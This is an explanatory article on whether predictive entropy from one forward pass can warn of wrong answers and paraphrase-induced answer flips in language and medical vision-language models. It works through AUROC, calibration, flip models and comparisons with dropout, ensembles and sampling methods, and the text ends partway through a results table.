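# Predictive entropy from one forward pass as a warning of errors and paraphrase flips in language models

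## What are predictive entropy, a paraphrase flip and AUROC?

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a language model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a question. It is close to zero when one answer takes nearly all the probability, and highest when all answers are equally likely. Computing it takes only one run of the model, so researchers have tried using it to flag answers that are wrong or that change when somebody rewords the question.

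*Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) introduces its study with an invented case that includes both an error and a paraphrase flip. A radiologist asks a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) whether a chest X-ray shows pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model answers "yes" with a probability of 94%. This answer is wrong, and it changes to "no" when the radiologist rewords the question slightly.

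### From logits to entropy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model on one input, a forward pass, ends with a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Logits can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

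p(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum of exp(z(j)) over all candidates j

Here z(i) is the logit of candidate i. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities.

For yes/no questions Sadanandan and Behzadan take the logits at the first position of the model's answer and keep just two of them, the one for "Yes" and the one for "No". The yes logit minus the no logit is the margin, m. With two candidates softmax shrinks to

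p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A positive margin means "yes" and a negative one means "no". Each extra unit multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 2.7. The 94% in the radiologist's case corresponds to a margin of 2.75. That percentage is the share for "yes" of the probability on those two words alone, and it excludes any probability the model placed on other words, such as "possibly" or "the".

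Predictive entropy then takes the probabilities and boils them down to one number:

H = −sum of p × ln p over the possible answers

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the margin is 0.5, p(yes) is 0.62 and p(no) is 0.38, so the two terms of the sum are 0.295 and 0.368 and the entropy is 0.66 nats. If the margin is 3, p(yes) is 0.95, the terms are 0.046 and 0.145, and the entropy is 0.19 nats. With two answers, entropy is highest at a margin of zero, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

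| Margin | Probability of the leading answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2.75 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

On yes/no questions, entropy depends on the size of the margin but not its sign, and it falls as the margin grows. Ranking answers from most to least confident therefore gives the same order whether one uses entropy, the probability of the leading answer or the size of the margin. With three or more options, these rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04, although the top probability is the same in both. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of options, to ln 4 = 1.39 nats for a four-option question.

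Predictive entropy is calculated without using the correct answer. The radiologist's wrong "yes" has an entropy of 0.23 nats, a third of the maximum, and a correct "yes" at 94% would have the same entropy. Whether entropy is a useful warning is therefore an empirical question about how often high entropy and bad answers occur together.

### Errors and flips

An error is an answer that differs from the reference answer, so counting errors requires an answer key. A paraphrase flip is a change in the model's answer when the question is reworded but keeps its meaning. Counting flips requires a second wording of the question, but no answer key. It also requires deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, because otherwise two runs might differ by chance.

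The same two researchers, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), measured a flip in an earlier paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google, two questions about one X-ray. "Is there pleural effusion?" produced a margin of 8.75, a practically certain "yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" produced −0.625, a weak "no". By the formulas above, the entropy is about 0.002 nats for the first wording and 0.65 for the second, so a user who typed the first would have had no warning. The pair comes from a set of 158 cases selected because the answer flipped, so it doesn't show how common such jumps are.

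On a yes/no question, a flip means that one of the two answers is wrong, and it could be either one. On an open-ended question, both can be wrong in different ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, was right on 16.9% of a set of factual questions in the original wording, and also on 16.9% when the researchers took the majority verdict over all wordings. Yet the two verdicts (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed for 23% of the questions. Across models and benchmarks, up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting verdicts, while accuracy mostly changed by less than five percentage points.

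An answer can also be stable and wrong. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma only to give consistent answers across paraphrases, it came to answer "yes" to everything. It no longer flipped, but its accuracy fell to chance. A warning system that detects errors may therefore not detect flips, or vice versa.

The definition of a flip also requires that the paraphrase keep the question's meaning. If the meaning shifts a little, a changed answer may be correct. For *PSF-Med*, a bank of 26,850 chest X-ray questions with paraphrases, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had a language model judge every pair, and kept a paraphrase only if it would get the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. A judge from another model family agreed on 458 of 500 pairs. Faghih and colleagues had human annotators check their paraphrases, and the annotators agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that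 the two questions asked the same thing. Agreement was high in both checks, but where a model flips on only a few percent of pairs, a few percent of faulty paraphrases could account for a fair share of the flips.

### Two flip rates

The flip rate can be measured per question or per pair, and the two rates can differ several-fold on the same data. The per-question rate is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. The per-pair rate is the share of original-paraphrase pairs in which the answers differ. For a single question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer, the per-question rate is 100% and the per-pair rate is 25%.

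The per-question rate never falls as more paraphrases are tried, because a question that has flipped once still counts as flipped. If every paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of flipping the answer, the per-question rate with k paraphrases is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one paraphrase, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The per-pair rate stays at 10%. Real flips cluster on certain questions, so the per-question rate rises more slowly. If half the questions never flip and the other half flip on 20% of paraphrases, the per-pair rate is still 10%, but the per-question rate with five paraphrases is 34% instead of 41%.

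In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 language models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. The share of questions for which a model gave the same answer to every wording fell with each paraphrase they added, and the decline was nearly the same when they added the paraphrases in reverse order. Across all six wordings, models on average gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of the questions.

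A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without both its counting rule and the number of paraphrases. *PSF-Med*, for example, defines the rate per question in its text, but the caption of its main results calls the figures per-paraphrase rates. In those results, MedGemma-4B has a flip rate of 6.7% on questions from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's archive of chest X-rays. In the paper on consistency training, the same model flips on 23 of 158 questions from the same archive, or 14.6%. The question sets also differ, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

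Both rates compare paraphrases with an original wording, so if only the original gets a different answer, every pair counts as a flip. As a check, Sadanandan and Behzadan also computed the share of all paraphrase pairs whose answers differ, using 500 questions. This share correlated at 0.94 with their usual rate and left the ranking of the models unchanged.

### AUROC: counting pairs in the right order

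AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well entropy separates bad cases from good ones. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases falsely flagged, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score (here, entropy) than a randomly chosen good one. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses this probability as the definition of AUROC.

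One can compute AUROC by counting pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A pair is in the right order if the wrong answer has the higher entropy. Suppose a model gives six answers. Two are wrong, with entropies of 0.66 and 0.40 nats, and four are right, with entropies of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 nats. That makes eight pairs. The wrong answer at 0.66 is above all four right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.40 is above three of them. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875. A tied pair counts as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 means that bad cases tend to get lower scores than good ones.

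The same entropies can also be tested as predictors of paraphrase flips. Suppose the answers with entropies 0.60 and 0.30 flip under paraphrase and the other four are stable. The 0.60 answer has higher entropy than three of the stable answers, and the 0.30 answer has higher entropy than two. The flipping answer therefore has the higher entropy in five of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. The earlier AUROC measures error detection, while this one measures flip prediction. Both use the same entropies but count different answers as bad cases, so a good value for one does not imply a good value for the other.

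AUROC has the advantage of not depending on how rare the bad cases are. A detector that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate if 90% of answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. This can also make a detector look more useful than it is, because when only one answer in a hundred is wrong, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. The threshold, which determines the share of questions the system still answers (its coverage), has to be chosen separately. AUROC is also less reliable on small samples. In the example above, swapping a single pair changes it by 0.125.

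### Calibration is a different property

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. For example, if a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by the probability of the chosen answer, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan use 15 bins.

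A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might give ten yes/no answers, five with a probability of 99% that are all right and five with a probability of 90% that are all wrong. Every wrong answer has a higher entropy (0.33 nats) than every right one (0.06 nats), so the AUROC is 1. But the model's average probability is 94.5%, and only half its answers are right. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.01 in one bin and 0.90 in the other, which averages to an ECE of 45.5%. Conversely, a model that gives every answer a probability of 70% and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because all its scores are tied.

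The difference between ranking and calibration has been known for a decade. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the probability of the top answer to tell right classifications from wrong ones, but warned that this probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". Temperature scaling, the standard way to improve calibration, divides all margins by one constant fitted on held-out data. With a constant of 2, a margin of 3 becomes 1.5 and the probability drops from 95% to 82%. The answer is still "yes", and answers that had smaller margins still do. On yes/no questions, ECE can therefore improve a great deal while AUROC on the same answers stays the same.

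### The cost of the alternatives

The model has to run once to answer anyway, so computing the entropy from that run adds a few lines of arithmetic. Other warnings need more runs. For example, sampling ten answers to see whether they agree takes ten times the computation. For 861 chest X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan list about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for one pass per question, and about 150 minutes for a method that needs ten passes per question.

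Testing for flips directly takes even more work. With five paraphrases, the model has to run six times per question, and the paraphrases have to be written and checked. *PSF-Med* used a language model to write five or six paraphrases of each question, and an average of 3.5 were left after the checks. A hospital could hardly do this for every question a doctor asks. Researchers still have to do it at least once, because they can't compute an AUROC for flip prediction without knowing which answers flip.

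## Why might one number warn of both errors and flips?

Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute both errors and paraphrase flips to answers that lie close to the model's decision boundary. On a yes/no question, the boundary is a margin of zero, where the answer switches from "no" to "yes". They argue that a slight change in how the model represents the question can reverse an answer near this boundary, where entropy is also high. The high entropy follows mathematically from the small margin, but the claim that these answers flip more often or are wrong more often is empirical and could be false.

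### Entropy and distance from the boundary

With two answers, p(yes) is the logistic function of the margin m. Differentiating the entropy with respect to m gives

dH/dm = −m × p × (1 − p)

Both p and 1 − p are positive, so the slope has the opposite sign to m. Entropy therefore rises until the margin reaches zero, then falls symmetrically. This is why entropy, top probability and absolute margin rank yes/no answers identically.

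Researchers in active learning, where a model picks the examples that people should label next, use all three scores to find uncertain examples. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) describes the scores as provably equivalent for two classes, and *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), which has only two classes, uses just the top probability. Sadanandan and Behzadan list softmax entropy and margin size as separate methods, but both rank their yes/no questions identically and get the same scores for MedGemma.

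Entropy scores are spaced differently from margins. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates the entropy near the boundary as ln 2 − δ²/2, where δ is the difference between the two probabilities. For a small margin m, δ is about m/2, so the entropy is about 0.693 − m²/8. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 lowers the entropy by only 0.03 nats, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by about 0.2. This spacing doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters when setting a threshold in nats.

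On yes/no questions, the formulas for entropy and margin guarantee that high entropy means a small margin. An experiment that finds that flips on these questions have high entropy therefore shows only that they have small margins. How strongly small margins are associated with flips or errors has to be measured.

### A simple model of flips

Suppose the original wording gives a margin of m, and each paraphrase adds a random shift from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The answer flips if the shift goes against the margin and is larger than it. For one paraphrase the probability is

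P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With k independent paraphrases, the probability of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − P)^k. For s = 1.5 this gives:

| Absolute margin | Entropy (nats) | Flip under one paraphrase | At least one flip under five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 37% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 25% | 77% |
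| 2 | 0.37 | 9% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

These percentages are illustrative rather than measured. They are based on the assumptions that the shifts in margin are normally distributed around zero, have the same spread for every question, and are independent across paraphrases of the same question.

The value of 1.5 for s is at least realistic. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording moved MedGemma's margin by an average of 1.63 logits on questions from MIMIC-CXR and 1.08 on questions from PadChest, a Spanish archive of chest X-rays. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute shift is about 0.8 × s, so s would be about 2.0 on the first set and 1.4 on the second. After consistency training, the average shifts were 0.33 and 0.35, so s would be about 0.4 on both. At that value, at least one of five paraphrases would flip a margin of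 0.5 in 43% of cases, compared with 90% when s is 1.5, and a margin of 1 in only 3%. The risk of flipping at a given entropy can therefore differ widely between models.

The training results also allow a rough check of the model. If the original margins had not changed, flips should have fallen about in proportion to the shifts. The average shift fell by 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 68% on PadChest, but the flip rate fell by only 70% and 43%. Either the training also moved more answers towards the boundary, or it left some large shifts in place.

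*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) analyses a similar model, in which rewording adds noise from a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. The paper proves that the share of rewordings that keep the answer is then exactly the probability the language model gave to that answer. At a margin of 0.5, one rewording flips the answer 38% of the time, practically the same as in the table. At a margin of 3, it flips the answer 4.7% of the time, about twice as often as in the table, so the shape of the noise matters most for confident answers.

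Their proof covers questions with two possible answers. The noise had a roughly logistic distribution when they checked it for one model, Mistral-7B, on multiple-choice science questions, but they note that its width is unknown in general. The assumption that the noise is centred on zero also looks doubtful for some of their rewordings. Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions dropped from 74% to 60% with the most verbose kind of rewording, and they suspect that it had destroyed the meaning of some questions.

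A margin can also shrink well before the answer changes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed accents from French questions in two steps. On one mathematics question, Qwen3-14B kept the correct answer after the first step, but the answer's probability changed. After one further edit, it switched to a wrong answer. These were spelling changes, not paraphrases, but the example shows the kind of gradual shrinking that the model assumes.

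### What breaks it

A yes/no answer can flip only if the shift is at least as large as the margin. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general version for any number of classes: an answer can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. Their experiments use image classifiers, but the proof holds for any classifier. With a margin of 3, for instance, the smallest change that can flip the answer lowers the leading logit by 1.5 and raises its rival by 1.5. This change has length 2.12.

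A flip can therefore come from a small margin or a large shift. When all shifts are tiny, flips depend almost entirely on the margin. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) studies the same language model run at different numerical precisions. The rounding moves a typical logit by only about 0.03, so the most probable token changes only where two tokens were almost tied. Rewording moves the margin by one or two logits on average, and by far more in some cases.

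If the width of the shifts, s, differs from question to question, entropy can rank flip risks in the wrong order. A question with a margin of 3 and s = 3 flips on 16% of paraphrases, while one with a margin of 1 and s = 0.4 flips on 0.6%, even though the second has three times the entropy.

MedGemma's two answers about pleural effusion, with margins of 8.75 and −0.625, are hard to explain with shifts of equal width. At s = 2.0, fewer than one paraphrase in 100,000 would overturn a margin of 8.75. Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of this shift to one feature, a recurring pattern in the network's internal activity, which was inactive for the first wording and strongly active for the second. Reversing the feature's change raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which undid 28% of the shift and returned the answer to "yes". Among 30 pairs of wordings with stable answers, the feature changed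 in only three. They tested the reversal on only this case, so it doesn't show how often a single feature causes a flip, but it suggests that some shifts come from particular wordings rather than random noise.

The model also fails if a wording pushes all answers in the same direction. Suppose it subtracts 1 from every margin. A "yes" at 0.5 and a "no" at −0.5 start with the same entropy, but the "yes" becomes a "no" while the "no" becomes firmer.

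Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a push of this kind in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*. They gave vision-language models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. The margin with the passage was close to a × m + b, where m is the margin without it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test of whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the passage roughly halved every margin and shifted it towards "no". The margin with the passage is zero when m = 1.91, so a "yes" needed an original margin above 1.91 to stay a "yes", while hardly any "no" was at risk of flipping. They attribute the shrinking to the passage drawing some of the model's attention away from the image and the question, and the shift to a bias that the passage adds.

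The push was strongest when a sentence introduced the passage as a caption possibly related to the image. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B then changed 42.0% of its answers, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, so nearly every flip must have gone from "yes" to "no". Flips were still most common at small margins in all the models, so entropy would still be somewhat useful as a warning. When most flips go the same way, the warning would improve if it also took into account whether the answer was "yes" or "no". But adding an unrelated passage is different from paraphrasing, and the effects of varied paraphrases may partly cancel out.

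### Errors follow a different logic

Unlike a flip, an error doesn't require the margin to move, so whether errors are more common near the boundary depends on how closely the model's probabilities match its accuracy. If the model is calibrated, the chance of an error is one minus the top probability, or 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 5% at a margin of 3, so errors become steadily rarer as entropy falls.

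This explanation requires accuracy to rise with the size of the margin, but it doesn't require full calibration. If accuracy doesn't rise with the margin, errors need not be concentrated near the boundary. For example, a model that has learned a false rule can apply it with a margin of 5, and its wrong answers will then have low entropy and stay the same under most paraphrases.

Flips and errors are also logically linked on yes/no questions. If the model gives one answer to 30% of a question's wordings and the other answer to 70%, it is wrong on either 30% or 70% of them. So if the model's answer flips often across wordings, it must be wrong on many of them.

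Kalita and Singh tested whether instability predicts errors beyond what the margin already predicts. They altered images slightly, for example by rotating or blurring them, and compared images with similar original margins. Among these, the size of the change in logits predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. In their image classifiers, instability and errors were therefore related almost entirely through the margin. The same may not be true of reworded questions, where the shifts are less uniform.

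Even perfect calibration does not make entropy a perfect detector. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers with a margin of 0.5 and half with a margin of 3. The error-detection AUROC is only 0.75, because 62% of the high-entropy answers are right. For the same answers, the flip model with s = 1.5 gives a flip-prediction AUROC of 0.77 with one paraphrase and 0.90 with five. With five paraphrases, nearly all the high-entropy answers flip at least once, so there are few false alarms. Two studies of the same model could therefore get quite different flip-prediction AUROCs just because one tried more paraphrases.

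### Three or more answers

With more than two possible answers, the three scores can rank questions differently. Suppose the answers to question A have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those to question B have 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13. B is riskier by entropy, with 1.11 nats against 0.74 for A. But A's top two answers are nearly tied, with a margin of 0.02 logits against 1.46 for B. If the model is calibrated, it is also more likely to be wrong on A (50%) than on B (40%).

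Entropy is high for B because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the unlikely answers, which has little to do with how close the top answer is to being overtaken. The different number of options is not the reason, since splitting A's last 1% between two options raises its entropy only to 0.75. If we extend the flip model to several answers, with independent shifts that give every gap between two logits a standard deviation of 1.5, one paraphrase flips A about half the time and B about a third of the time. B's three weaker alternatives together pose a real risk, but a smaller one than A's single close alternative.

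Temperature scaling can also reorder answers here, although it never does so on yes/no questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan do list slightly different selective-prediction scores with and without temperature scaling, but they set aside 15% of the questions to fit the temperature and computed the scaled results on the rest. Kalita and Singh write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by top probability unchanged. Strictly, this holds only for two answers, as A and B show:

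| Temperature | Top probability, A | Top probability, B | Entropy, A (nats) | Entropy, B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.32 |

At a temperature of 2, A overtakes B in top probability. At 0.5, their order by entropy reverses. Only the order by logit margin stays the same at every temperature, because temperature divides all margins by the same number. Changing the temperature can therefore change the AUROC of entropy on multiple-choice questions.

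### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

High entropy can have two different causes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity in the question, which more training data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty as a gap in what the model has learned, which more data could fill. Uncertainty about a shadow on an X-ray would be aleatoric if the shadow were so faint that experts would disagree about it, and epistemic if it were obvious to an expert but of a kind that was rare in the training data. A model could answer in both cases with a margin near zero, and the entropy would be the same.

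Separating the two requires a range of models that all fit the training data about equally well. The usual method averages their probabilities and splits the entropy of that average:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + mutual information

The models' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree, represents epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 0.693 nats, but the average entropy is only 0.056 nats and the remaining 0.637 nats come from disagreement.

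Ordinary training keeps just one of these models, and one forward pass gives one probability. In the second case, the entropy will be 0.056 nats whichever model the user has, so the model will look certain. Single-pass entropy therefore cannot show where uncertainty comes from, and it can miss uncertainty that comparing models would reveal. Mutual information also has problems. Grünefeld and colleagues cite work showing that it is not always highest when a model knows nothing.

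They propose an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that needs only one model. It adds a backward pass to compute how strongly the answer's probability, p, would respond to small changes in the model's weights. A stronger response means higher epistemic uncertainty. They assume that the uncertainty about the weights is equally large in every direction, which they defend as a reasonable approximation for large networks. Their aleatoric estimate needs only the forward pass and equals p × (1 − p). On yes/no questions, this again depends only on the size of the margin, so it ranks answers exactly as entropy does. Combining both estimates gave an average AUROC of 0.63 for detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but performed close to chance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

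## How well does entropy pick out wrong answers, and do extra passes do better?

Before today's language models existed, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested whether a classifier's own probabilities could reveal its errors. For *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), they trained image and text classifiers, scored each answer by the probability of the top class, and measured how well low scores picked out the errors. This method, the softmax baseline, needs no change to the classifier and no second run.

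| Task | Wrong answers | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 |
| News stories, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 0.89 |
| News stories, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 0.91 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 |

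Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested a rough scale for AUROC, which they admitted was debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 good, 0.7 to 0.8 fair, 0.6 to 0.7 poor, and below 0.6 a failure. All eight results are good or excellent. But where errors were rare, many alarms were false. For the handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.97, yet only 48% of the alarms were real errors, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of errors caught).

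The film reviews have only two classes, so entropy would also score exactly 0.82 there. For the other tasks they tried a second score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. With K classes it equals ln K − H, so it ranks answers in the reverse order of entropy. Its AUROCs correlated highly with those of the top probability. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the softmax baseline as hard to beat for its other use, detecting inputs unlike the training data.

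In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how well language models' probabilities indicate their accuracy. They tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed all the options and labelled each with a letter. A single token could then represent a whole answer, as on yes/no questions.

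Calibration was much worse in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Dividing its logits by 2.5, a form of temperature scaling, largely corrected this on three sets of questions. Temperature scaling doesn't affect AUROC on yes/no questions, so poor calibration after this training doesn't necessarily mean poor error detection.

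For free-form answers, Kadavath and colleagues tried several other scores. The one that took the least compute was the average negative log-probability of the tokens in one answer, which tended to be lower for correct answers to trivia questions. They also gave the model its own answer in a new prompt and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability of "true" P(True), and on short answers it worked better when the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model. They also trained an extra output to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. This output had an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA, the dataset they trained it on, but only 0.606 on a task of filling in missing words.

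### One pass against ten on chest X-rays

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compares single-pass entropy with two methods that need several passes. It is the revised version of the study with the radiologist's case, and many of its numbers differ widely from those in the first version.

The model is MedGemma-4B. Its image encoder turns the X-ray into 256 tokens, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the question. The researchers added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stayed fixed, to layers 15 to 19. They trained it on 2,000 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, with an objective that rewarded both correct answers and consistent answers across paraphrases.

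The main test set has 861 yes/no questions from PadChest, so the X-rays come from a different hospital and country than the training data. The adapter raised accuracy on these questions from 78.7% to 91.4%. The probabilities again come from the "Yes" and "No" logits at the first token of the answer.

| Method | Passes per question | Error-detection AUROC on PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from one pass | 1 | 0.862 |
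| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 0.856 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 5 | 0.751 |

The one-pass AUROC of 0.862 is good by Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale and close to the softmax baseline's on much simpler classifiers.

**Monte Carlo dropout** runs the model several times on the same question, each time with a different random set of the network's units switched off. Developers normally use this technique, called dropout, only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. The warning score is the entropy of the probabilities averaged across the runs, and mutual information measures how much the runs disagree.

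In this study the ten runs hardly disagreed at all. Only the adapter used dropout, at a rate of 5%, and it holds 4.38 million of the model's roughly four billion weights. Mutual information was just 0.0001 nats. When the runs differ only slightly, mutual information is approximately

variance of p / (2 × p × (1 − p))

For a question with p = 0.5, 0.0001 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points in p across passes. That is about 0.03 logits in the margin, whereas rewording a question moved MedGemma's margin by more than one logit on average. The ten passes were nearly identical, so averaging them could not change the ranking much. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.006 difference in AUROC includes zero (−0.002 to 0.017).

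This is weak evidence about dropout with larger effects, for example at a higher rate or throughout the model. Such dropout may be hard to set up, however. Grünefeld and colleagues excluded Monte Carlo dropout from their comparison because it requires a model trained with dropout, and theirs had none.

**An ensemble** is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the adapter five times from different random starting points and averaged the five probabilities for each question. These probabilities varied far more than those from the dropout runs, with mutual information of 0.057 nats. If the average probability is 0.5, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between adapters.

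Yet the ensemble was worse at detecting errors, by 0.111 in AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.154). Its accuracy was only 72.6%, because some of the five adapters did badly on the new hospital's X-rays. The ensemble made about 236 errors and the single adapter 74, so if each method was judged on its own answers, the two AUROCs were measured on quite different sets of errors.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested both methods on 196 MIMIC-CXR questions, which came from the training hospital. The ensemble answered 85.7% correctly, compared with 80.6% for a single pass. The error rate among answered questions, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 3.0% for the ensemble and 6.0% for a single pass.

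Part of this advantage comes from the ensemble making fewer errors. If a method's overall error rate is e, abstaining at random gives an average of e, and abstaining in a perfect order gives e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). For one pass, these averages are 19.4% and 2.0%, so its 6.0% is 77% of the way from random to perfect. For the ensemble, they are 14.3% and 1.1%, so its 3.0% is 86% of the way. The ensemble therefore also seems to rank its answers better, although the comparison is based on only 38 errors for one pass and 28 for the ensemble. The training images also overlap with the test images, which may have helped both.

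Sadanandan and Behzadan call their multi-pass baselines "deliberately plain". For example, they gave all five adapters equal weight and did not drop those that performed badly. Their results support using a single pass instead of these particular methods at a new hospital, but a better-built ensemble might still do better than a single pass.

### Twelve models on harder questions

MedGemma's adapter had been trained for one kind of question, which the model usually answered correctly. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (VQA is visual question answering), Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on harder and more varied questions, without training them further. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight kinds of medical image, such as MRI scans and microscope images. Each question had two to five options, and they prompted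 the models to start each answer with the letter of the chosen option.

Of the eight uncertainty measures compared, three use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Two count how often sampled answers agree, and another computes the entropy of the sampled answers' own probabilities. The last two use a separate model to turn each sampled answer into a vector and measure how far apart the vectors are.

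The simplest method, the negative log-probability of the chosen option's token, was usually the best at detecting errors. After allowing for chance differences, it was among the best methods on 11 of the 12 models. The table compares it with the share of sampled answers that disagree with the majority, and with EigenEmbed, one of the vector methods.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, chosen option's token | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, EigenEmbed |
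|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.598 | 0.557 | 0.549 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5% | 0.621 | 0.595 | 0.594 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.516 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.591 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.534 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 0.636 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.656 | 0.639 | 0.632 |
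| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.571 | 0.570 |
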